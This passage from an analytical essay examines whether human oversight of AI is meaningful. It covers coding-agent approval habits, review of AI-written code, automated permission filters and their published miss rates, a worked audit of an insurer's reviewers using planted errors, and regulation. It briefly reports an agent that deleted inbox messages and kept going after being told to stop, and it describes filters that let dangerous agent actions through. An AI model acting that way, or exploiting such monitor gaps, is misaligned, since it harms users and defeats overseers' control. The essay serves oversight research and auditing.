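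Anthropic concludes that these users have changed how they supervise. A programmer who lets every command run but stops the agent on seeing it edit the wrong file is still overseeing it, using what Baum and Laux call a switch instead of a gate. An approval log would record only automatic consent.

This is plausible, but the figures are averages, so they don't show that the people who approve everything are the same people who interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

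Watching also works only if the person sees the problem in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Some harm also happens too quickly to interrupt. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic judged that they made up only 0.8% of actions in a sample from its public API, the service through which other companies build on its models. For these actions, approval beforehand is much more useful than a chance to intervene.

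### Twice as much code, less human review

Programmers can also check an agent's work when it is finished. They usually submit code as a "pull request", a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

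| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If reviewers were missing more defects, we might expect that share to rise.

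However, a reversal requires someone to notice the defect after approval. If r is the share of approved defects that someone later notices and reverses, then

reversals per change submitted = q × (1 − d) × r

The reversal rate can stay flat even if reviewers catch fewer defects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are defective. If reviewers catch 50 and developers later reverse a fifth of the 50 that get through, there are ten reversals. If reviewers catch only 20 and developers reverse an eighth of the 80 that get through, there are still ten. The share reversed could easily fall in this way, because people who no longer read the code are less likely to notice what is wrong with it. The rate could also stay flat because the AI writes fewer defects than people did, which would offset weaker review.

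Reversals are good evidence about defects that break something within days, but they provide little evidence about undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. He et al. make a similar point and claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also checked whether developers were repairing AI-written changes instead of reversing them. Bug fixes became more common after such changes, but so did new features, by about the same amount.

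AI-written code drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review than similar changes by the same author in the same month, so reviewers had not simply stopped caring about it. The decline happened across the whole company, as more changes went in without a human reviewer.

The pattern in open-source software is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at AI projects from 224 organisations. Human review was typically 8.1 percentage points less common for pull requests with traces of AI, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. For people who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before these agents were in use, so part of the shortfall probably reflects how they already worked.

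### Letting a filter handle routine requests

Developers are now replacing most permission prompts with automated screening. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The agent can read files and edit code inside the project without screening. For riskier steps, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and uses more reasoning to reconsider any step it rejects. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A magistrate, by contrast, has little except the officer's explanation.

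OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes its filter as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the filter's effect with 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do only limited damage. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a second AI agent reviews them instead and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to proceed in four of those seven cases and stops to ask the user in the other three.

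Cursor, another maker of coding tools, reports a similar reduction. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its filter blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They also ran the same test cases repeatedly, which a court cannot do with a judge, and took mixed results, such as six allowed and four blocked, as a sign that the filter's instructions were unclear.

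Anthropic and OpenAI have published these error rates:

| Filter | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Codex | Artificial actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| Codex | Artificial attacks through hidden instructions | 0.7% |

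Claude Code's filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary use. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that it should have blocked, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The filter's quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of those actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, so Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it.

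OpenAI's filter approved 99.1% of real requests, which the company measured against requests that users had approved. User approval is a weak standard, since the article reporting this figure also says that tired users approve commands they don't understand.

Both companies tested their own products, but the gap between Anthropic's filter and its testers is too large to dismiss. The filter blocked 89% of the commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the filter is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the commands still get through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

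Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users generally choose their own mode and may choose differently for different work. The percentages also depend on what led the safety systems to flag a session.

### Fewer and more serious decisions

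Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. A filter with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate would flag about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the flagged actions would find about one in six dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. The person would also have time to read all 48 requests properly.

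But the person never sees the other two dangerous actions. Reading everything might not have helped much, at least for people like Anthropic's testers. The filter let through 116 of the dangerous commands in that experiment, and the testers caught six of them, or 5%. They caught 15% of the commands that the filter blocked, so the commands the filter missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

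Relying on one filter exposes every user to the same blind spots, which attackers can look for, but it also lets one repair protect everyone. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's filter and Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The agent can also try again after the filter refuses an action, so Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

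Some courts also screen requests before the judge sees them, but there a defective application has to get past both the screener and the judge. A prosecutor who reads draft affidavits can send back the weak ones and forward the rest, and the judge still rules on every warrant. If the prosecutor stops 83% of defective applications and the judge stops 60% of those that remain, together they stop 93%. An AI filter, by contrast, approves apparently harmless actions itself and forwards only the doubtful ones. At the same rates, the filter would flag 83% of dangerous actions and the person reviewing them would stop 60% of those, or about 50% of all dangerous actions. In practice the figure should be higher, because the agent often drops a blocked action without asking anyone.

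Judges may relax because a prosecutor has already screened the applications, which makes defects rarer. The AI filter has the opposite effect, making dangerous actions more common in the user's queue and giving the user more reason to stay alert. It is more like a court clerk who could issue routine warrants alone and passed only the doubtful ones to a judge. The judge could read those carefully, but the clerk's judgement would be the only safeguard for most searches.

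## How to measure whether human oversight of an AI system is real

Several figures together can come close to showing whether human review of an AI system's decisions is real. No single figure is enough, because each has an innocent explanation and most are easy to game.

This worked audit uses the insurer from the earlier examples, with invented figures. The insurer's AI system proposes to refuse 2,000 claims a day and writes a 400-word summary of each. Five employees, each paid for seven hours a day, must approve or override the proposals, which the software assigns at random. They override 1%, or 20 a day. A proposal is defective if it would wrongly deny a customer's claim. In a test, the employees catch 12 of 100 planted errors.

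### What to record

For each proposal, the log should show when the employee opened it, which documents they looked at, when they decided, and why. It should also record the employee's identity, how the software chose them, and any earlier attempt at the same action. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends recording both the system's proposed action and the person's final one. Without both, nobody can calculate an override rate. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission platform, adds the model's version and the confidence score on the screen, so that the organisation can later reconstruct what the employee saw.

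With these records, a set of planted errors and a sample of reread files, an auditor can calculate eight indicators.

| Indicator | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity ratio | Paid seconds per item ÷ seconds needed to read it | Staffing, volume, timed reading |
| Too-fast share | Approvals quicker than the item can be read ÷ all approvals | Opening and decision times, word counts |
| Link between time and content | Rank correlation of length and time; median time for high-risk items ÷ median for low-risk ones | The same, plus a risk label |
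| Override rate | Overrides ÷ machine decisions | Proposed and final decisions |
| Spread | Highest reviewer's override rate − lowest reviewer's | Reviewer's identity, random assignment |
| Concentration and resubmission | Effective number of reviewers ÷ reviewers on duty; refused actions later approved unchanged ÷ refused actions | Duty records, full history of each action |
| Planted errors caught | Planted errors refused ÷ planted errors reviewed | A secret list of the plants |
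| Blind second review | Defects found ÷ approved items reread | A random sample, with the first decision hidden |

### Sixty-three seconds for 400 words

The five employees have 126,000 paid seconds a day, or 63 for each proposal. Reading a 400-word summary at 238 words a minute takes about 101 seconds. The capacity ratio is therefore 63 ÷ 101, or 0.62, so even diligent employees can read at most about 62% of the summaries at ordinary speed. The insurer could have calculated before hiring anyone that it would need about eight people to read every summary once.

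A low ratio can be harmless. If 150 of the 400 words are boilerplate, the other 250 take 63 seconds to read, and the team can just keep up. But the insurer could reach the same ratio by having the AI system write shorter summaries, which might leave out the email on which a claim depends. The auditor should therefore time careful employees as they review a sample of claims and open the documents they need. If checking the documents adds two minutes per claim, the insurer needs 18 reviewers.

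Even a ratio well above 1 means only that the employees had time to read. The auditor needs the log to see whether they used it. At 500 words a minute, which Hashimoto gave as the practical limit for skimming, 400 words take 48 seconds. If the employees spent less than that on 1,188 of the day's 1,980 approvals, the too-fast share is 60%, and they did not fully read most of the summaries they approved.

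Some fast approvals are reasonable, for example when a claim is nearly identical to the one before it. The auditor should read a sample of the fastest approvals before criticising anyone.

Employees can also lower the too-fast share without reading more, by leaving claims open while they do something else or by opening ten at once so that ten clocks run at the same time. Overlapping clocks are easy to detect because the times add up to more than the working day. An employee who handles 400 claims and appears to spend 101 seconds on each has logged 11.2 hours in a seven-hour shift.

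The link between review time and content is harder to fake by hand. To measure it with a rank correlation, the auditor ranks the claims by summary length and by review time, then calculates how well the two rankings agree. Claims left open over lunch distort a rank correlation much less than an ordinary one. A result near zero suggests that employees give a long summary no more attention than a short one, but it could also mean that the summaries are all about the same length or that the decisive fact is always in the same place. Software that delayed the "approve" button in proportion to the word count would produce a high correlation even if nobody read the summaries.

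Human review needs to be checked separately by level of risk and by what the AI recommended. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes an employer whose recruitment software marked candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator concluded that the software alone had rejected the red candidates.

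If a manager spends five minutes on each of 20 green candidates and five seconds on each of 80 red ones, the average is 64 seconds, which looks respectable but hides how briefly the manager reviewed the red ones. The auditor should therefore calculate every indicator separately for each kind of recommendation. Doing so would also reveal differences like the one in Allegheny County, where hotline staff were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

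### The employee who overrides too much

A low override rate, like a high approval rate, may only mean that the AI system is good. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends tracking the override rate and warns that a low one "may signal rubber-stamping". Employees can raise the rate by overriding the system's decisions on low-value claims at random, and managers can raise it by counting every small edit to a letter as an override.

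A breakdown by employee is more useful. Say four of the five override 0.5% of proposals and the fifth overrides 3%, which averages out at 1%. Over 20 working days each of them handles 8,000 proposals. If all five had the same 1% chance of overriding each one, they would override about 80 each, with a standard deviation of

√(8,000 × 1% × 99%) ≈ 9

If all five employees applied the same standard, chance would seldom take anyone's overrides outside the range from 62 to 98. Four of them override 40 claims each and the fifth overrides 240, so they are clearly applying different standards. The software assigns claims at random, so the gap can't be explained by the insurer sending the fifth employee the hardest claims.

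IMDA also recommends using data analysis to find "outlier" reviewers, because unusual decisions may be a sign of compromised oversight. In this team the outlier is the fifth employee, and a manager who treated the difference as a fault might retrain the one person who is doing the job. Each employee received 20 planted errors, and the fifth caught eight while the other four caught one each. With so few planted errors, the fifth employee's true detection rate could be anywhere from 22% to 61%, but the combined rate for the other four is probably between 2% and 12%, so the difference in detection is real.

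Publishing each person's override rate would probably destroy this evidence. Employees would see the average and drift towards it, so the spread would shrink even if nobody caught any more errors.

Concentration matters less for the insurer, because its software assigns the claims. Where requesters choose the reviewer or cases come from a shared queue, the auditor can calculate the effective number of reviewers, as the San Diego study did. The calculation should account for who was on duty, because part-time hours are a common innocent reason for an uneven split. The figure will be wrong if employees share a login.

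Resubmission is a bigger worry for AI agents than for insurance claims. A high rate of approval on resubmission may only mean that reviewers corrected mistaken refusals, so the auditor has to read both requests and the reasons. If an agent opens a new request each time, the measured rate will stay at zero unless the log links requests for the same action.

### How many planted errors are enough

The team caught 12 of 100 planted errors, an estimated detection rate of 12%. The 95% interval, the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced this result, runs from about 7% to 20%. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that the team misses most errors of this kind.

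The number of plants an auditor needs depends on the question. To estimate a detection rate d to within a margin m, the auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) ÷ m²

The number of plants needed for a given margin of error is largest when d is 50%, so that is the safe assumption when d is unknown. A margin of ten percentage points then takes 96 plants. Showing that a review is very poor takes fewer. If reviewers caught 5% of errors, they would miss all of 60 plants only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰), so a team that catches none of 60 almost certainly catches fewer than about 5%.

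| What the auditor wants to know | Planted errors needed | Working days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Whether detection is below 10% | 29, if reviewers catch none | 2 |
| Whether detection is below 5% | 60, if reviewers catch none | 3 |
| The team's rate, within ten points | Up to 96 | 5 |
| The team's rate, within five points | Up to about 384 | 20 |
| Each of five reviewers' rates, within ten points | Up to 480 | 24 |

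Twenty plants a day would make up 1% of the insurer's queue and take about 21 minutes of the team's 35 paid hours.

Planting errors can distort the result. Adding errors to another 1% of the insurer's proposals makes little difference if 8% are already defective, but if only one in 1,000 is defective, it makes errors 11 times as common. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so the test will then overstate how well employees do on an ordinary day. An auditor who suspects this can plant errors at a lower rate and run the test for longer.

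A team may score low because the planted errors were too hard to find. To check, the auditor can give the same files to an experienced employee with no time limit. If that person catches 90%, the conditions of the review explain the team's 12%. If that person catches 30%, the errors are hard to find in any conditions, and the insurer needs to give reviewers better information before it gives them more time.

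Plants can also be too easy, and a manager who wants a good score has a reason to make them easy. Somebody outside the claims department should write them, using the kinds of mistakes that appeals and earlier audits have uncovered, in roughly the same proportions. Reviewers may also learn to recognise plants by an irrelevant sign, such as the customer having no earlier claims. The auditor can test for this by mixing plants with real defective claims and asking an employee to pick out the plants. If the employee does no better than chance, the plants are realistic enough.

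### Between 7 and 313 wrong refusals a day

The auditor can now estimate how many defective proposals get through. The approval-rate formula from earlier, rearranged to find the defect share, is

q = (override rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

If the employees never override a sound proposal (f = 0) and catch real errors as often as planted ones, q is 1% ÷ 12%, or 8.3%. About 167 of the day's 2,000 proposals are then defective. The employees catch 20, so about 147 customers a day wrongly lose their claims.

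Both assumptions are doubtful. The table shows how many defective proposals employees would approve each day if they caught real errors half or twice as often as planted ones, and if they wrongly overrode a small share of sound proposals.

| Detection rate for real errors | f = 0 | f = 0.5% | f = 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 313 | 171 | 37 |
| 12% | 147 | 77 | 16 |
| 24% | 63 | 32 | 7 |

Even a small false-refusal rate (f) can greatly change the result. If an employee wrongly overrides one sound proposal in 200, those mistakes account for nearly half of all overrides, because sound proposals are so common. At f = 1%, every override could be a mistake, and the queue might contain no defects. An auditor who reports 147 without testing f could be wrong by a factor of ten.

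Measuring f directly takes a lot of work. The employees would have to approve about 600 proposals known to be sound, without a single override, before the auditor could be confident that f was below 0.5%. Rereading the overrides is much cheaper, since there are only 20 a day. The number of defects that get through is

correct overrides × (1 − d) ÷ d

If a careful reader finds that ten of the day's 20 overrides were right, about 73 defective proposals got through. If all 20 were right, the estimate is 147 again. Both estimates still depend on d, and the interval of 7% to 20% for d gives a range of about 80 to 266 for the second.

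Comparing the employees' results provides another check. The software assigns proposals at random, so everyone should face the same defect share, q. If f is zero, q is 3% ÷ 40%, or 7.5%, based on the fifth employee's figures, and 0.5% ÷ 5%, or 10%, based on the others'. These estimates are close enough for samples this small. A large gap would have suggested that the plants were unrepresentative or that someone was overriding sound proposals.

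In a blind second review, which doesn't depend on planted errors, an experienced reader decides 300 approved claims again from the original documents. The reader doesn't see the AI's summary or the first decision. If 147 defective proposals a day get through, they make up 7.4% of approvals, and the reader should find about 22 in the sample. Finding 22 would put the true daily number between roughly 97 and 215. If the reader finds only three, the insurer should suspect that its planted errors were much harder to catch than real ones or that most of its overrides were wrong.

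At ten minutes a claim, 300 claims take 50 hours, so the insurer might do this once a quarter. A bad result might only mean that the two readers applied different standards, so disputed claims need a third opinion. A manager could make the result look better by choosing a lenient second reader or leaving complicated claims out of the sample. Someone independent should choose the reader and draw the sample after the employees have made their decisions.

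If the reader also receives the overridden claims, unmarked and in their natural proportion, the insurer can estimate the detection rate for real errors:

d ≈ defects that both reviewers found ÷ defects that the second reviewer found

Suppose the second reader reviews 1,000 proposals and finds 80 defective, and the employees had overridden ten of those 80. The estimated share of defective proposals that employees catch is 12.5%. This estimate will be too high if the employees and the second reader both tend to catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. False alarms by the second reader lower the estimate.

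It is fairer to call this insurer's review "weak" than "nominal". If most of the 20 daily overrides are correct, the review still saves several thousand customers a year from a wrongful refusal, but it misses far more errors than it catches. The fifth employee makes 12 of the 20 overrides, and the other four, who earn four-fifths of the wages, provide oversight that is close to nominal.

### How to plant errors without harming anyone

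A planted error that an employee approves must not lead to a real refusal. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes, but only in test environments, because in live operation it could cause a real error. In its example, a system that controls an insulin pump proposes the wrong dose, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose.

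People know when they are taking a separate test, and they will probably be more alert than on an ordinary afternoon after reviewing 300 claims, so the result is best read as an upper limit on their usual performance. A separate test is still useful for decisions that take effect immediately and could injure someone, because the insurer's approach below would be too risky for them and a rough upper limit is better than nothing.

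An insurer can plant errors in the live queue because a refusal takes effect only when the insurer sends a letter. It can copy a closed claim, change the names and dates, introduce a mistake and attach the copy to a fictitious customer. The system that sends letters and payments should have no record of that customer, so a reviewer's approval triggers neither. Altering a real customer's open claim would be simpler and more realistic, but failing to undo the change even once would cause the harm the review is meant to prevent.

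Some further precautions take little effort. At the end of each day, the auditor should check that every plant that went into the queue has come out. If one is missing, the insurer should hold all of that day's refusals until somebody finds it. IMDA similarly advises refusing an AI agent's actions by default when the approval system breaks down. The insurer must also keep plants out of its statistics and any training data for the AI system, or the system may learn from deliberate errors.

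Employees should know that the insurer plants errors, but not when or which ones. Secret tests would damage trust once someone found out, and announcing the tests does little harm to the measurement if they continue all year. Telling employees privately which errors they missed also helps train them. Disciplining someone for a single missed error would be unfair, since the sample is far too small, and would encourage employees to warn one another.

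For an AI agent, the software can display a dangerous command and block it from running whatever the user clicks. Courts could not easily copy either method, because an officer would have to swear to a false affidavit. They could instead have judges review mock applications in training, or have a second judge review real ones without knowing the first judge's decision.

### Why minimum timers and refusal quotas fail

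If a manager locked the "approve" button for 101 seconds because 60% of approvals are too fast, the five employees could handle at most 1,250 proposals a day, leaving 750 in the queue every evening. The insurer would have to hire three more people, let some refusals through without review, or tolerate employees opening several claims at once. Even with more staff, the log would fill with reviews lasting 102 or 103 seconds, and the auditor could no longer tell which claims an employee had skimmed.

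It would be better to ask for evidence of reading. On a random sample of claims, the software could prompt the employee to enter a fact that appears only in the original documents, such as the date on the customer's email. This also takes some time, but only on those claims, and a wrong answer would show the auditor that the employee may not have read the documents.

Refusal quotas do more direct damage. Suppose the insurer decides that a 1% override rate is suspiciously low and requires 5%, or 100 overrides a day. The employees already override the 20 proposals that look wrong to them, so they have to find 80 more. If they pick those at random from the other 1,980, of which 147 are defective, they will stop about six more wrong refusals and override 74 sound proposals. An employee who can still tell good proposals from bad will do somewhat better. But the override rate will be 5% every day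 regardless of the quality of the proposals or the reviews, so the insurer will no longer be able to learn anything about either from it.

Managers who insist on a target should base it on both the share of planted errors a reviewer catches and the number of sound proposals the reviewer wrongly overrides. The detection rate isn't enough by itself, because a reviewer who overrides everything catches every planted error.

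### What regulators ask for

Regulators have begun to ask for some of these records, but the records are better evidence of whether a person was involved than of what that person caught.

The most prominent law on human oversight of AI is the EU's AI Act. Its oversight rule, whose current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The article sets no minimum for reading time or errors caught, so a company could satisfy much of its wording by providing a well-designed override button, even if nobody used it.

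The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published in July 2026, also delayed the start of these duties. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, and Article 14 is in Section 2. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reports that the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

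UK law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and requires safeguards if such a decision seriously affects someone. The same definition has applied fully to law-enforcement data since 5 February 2026, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, says that the person involved should assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, and have the training and authority to change it. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement.

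Under that reading, the five people in the worked example cannot meaningfully review 2,000 proposals at 63 seconds each if a proper review takes longer. The insurer could hire more reviewers, or it could accept that many of its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, subject to tighter limits where it uses health data or other sensitive information. Random sampling is still a good way to audit reviewers, but the draft guidance would not accept it as a replacement for them.

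A rule of this kind gives organisations a reason to overstate what their reviewers do. The ICO found that most of the employers it dealt with believed their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, while the evidence indicated that the tools were making those decisions. The European Commission's draft guidelines would close a similar loophole in the AI Act. Under them, a system stays high-risk however much a person is involved, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*.

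The most practical British advice is in *Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the regulator, the ICO. *Human review* tells organisations to log each override with the reasons, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and document the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error rate when people test the system. It also calls for a way to overturn decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer". Its optional measures include "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information. The procedure is unclear from the wording, but its stated purpose is to ensure that the reviewer's input is meaningful, which is also the purpose of planted errors.

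The table compares the measures in each set of provisions on human oversight. A dash means that they do not specify one.

| | Legal force | Time | Overrides | Known errors | Second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | — | Reviewers must be able to override | — | Two people for remote biometric identification |
| UK, ICO toolkit | Advice | Manageable caseloads | Log with reasons | Optional "mystery shopping" | Process for re-review |
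| Singapore, IMDA | Advice | Track response times | Track the rate and outliers | — | — |
| Spain, AESIA | Advice | — | Record proposed and final actions | Forced errors, in test environments only | As in Article 14 |

Dutch guidance from July 2025 also calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override and continuing measurement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Singapore's framework comes closest to listing indicators, but those it names are among the easiest to game. A company could report a reasonable override rate and response times long enough for careful review while its reviewers missed 88% of the errors.

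So far, penalties have discouraged companies from having no human reviewer more than from having a poor one. The Dutch authority treated Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings as automated decisions because no person had taken part. The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the case, reports in *Automated decisions* that the resulting fine was nearly €825 million. A fine of that size gives other companies a strong reason to put a person in the process, but less reason to find out what that person misses.

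The UK may go further. The ICO's draft guidance will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reported that a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November 2026, covered logging. The code could require organisations to report the share of planted errors their reviewers catch and the share of approved decisions that fail a blind second review, along with the sample sizes. Those two figures would be harder to fake than an override rate. An organisation the size of this insurer would need about a week of planting errors and 50 hours of rereading decisions to produce them.
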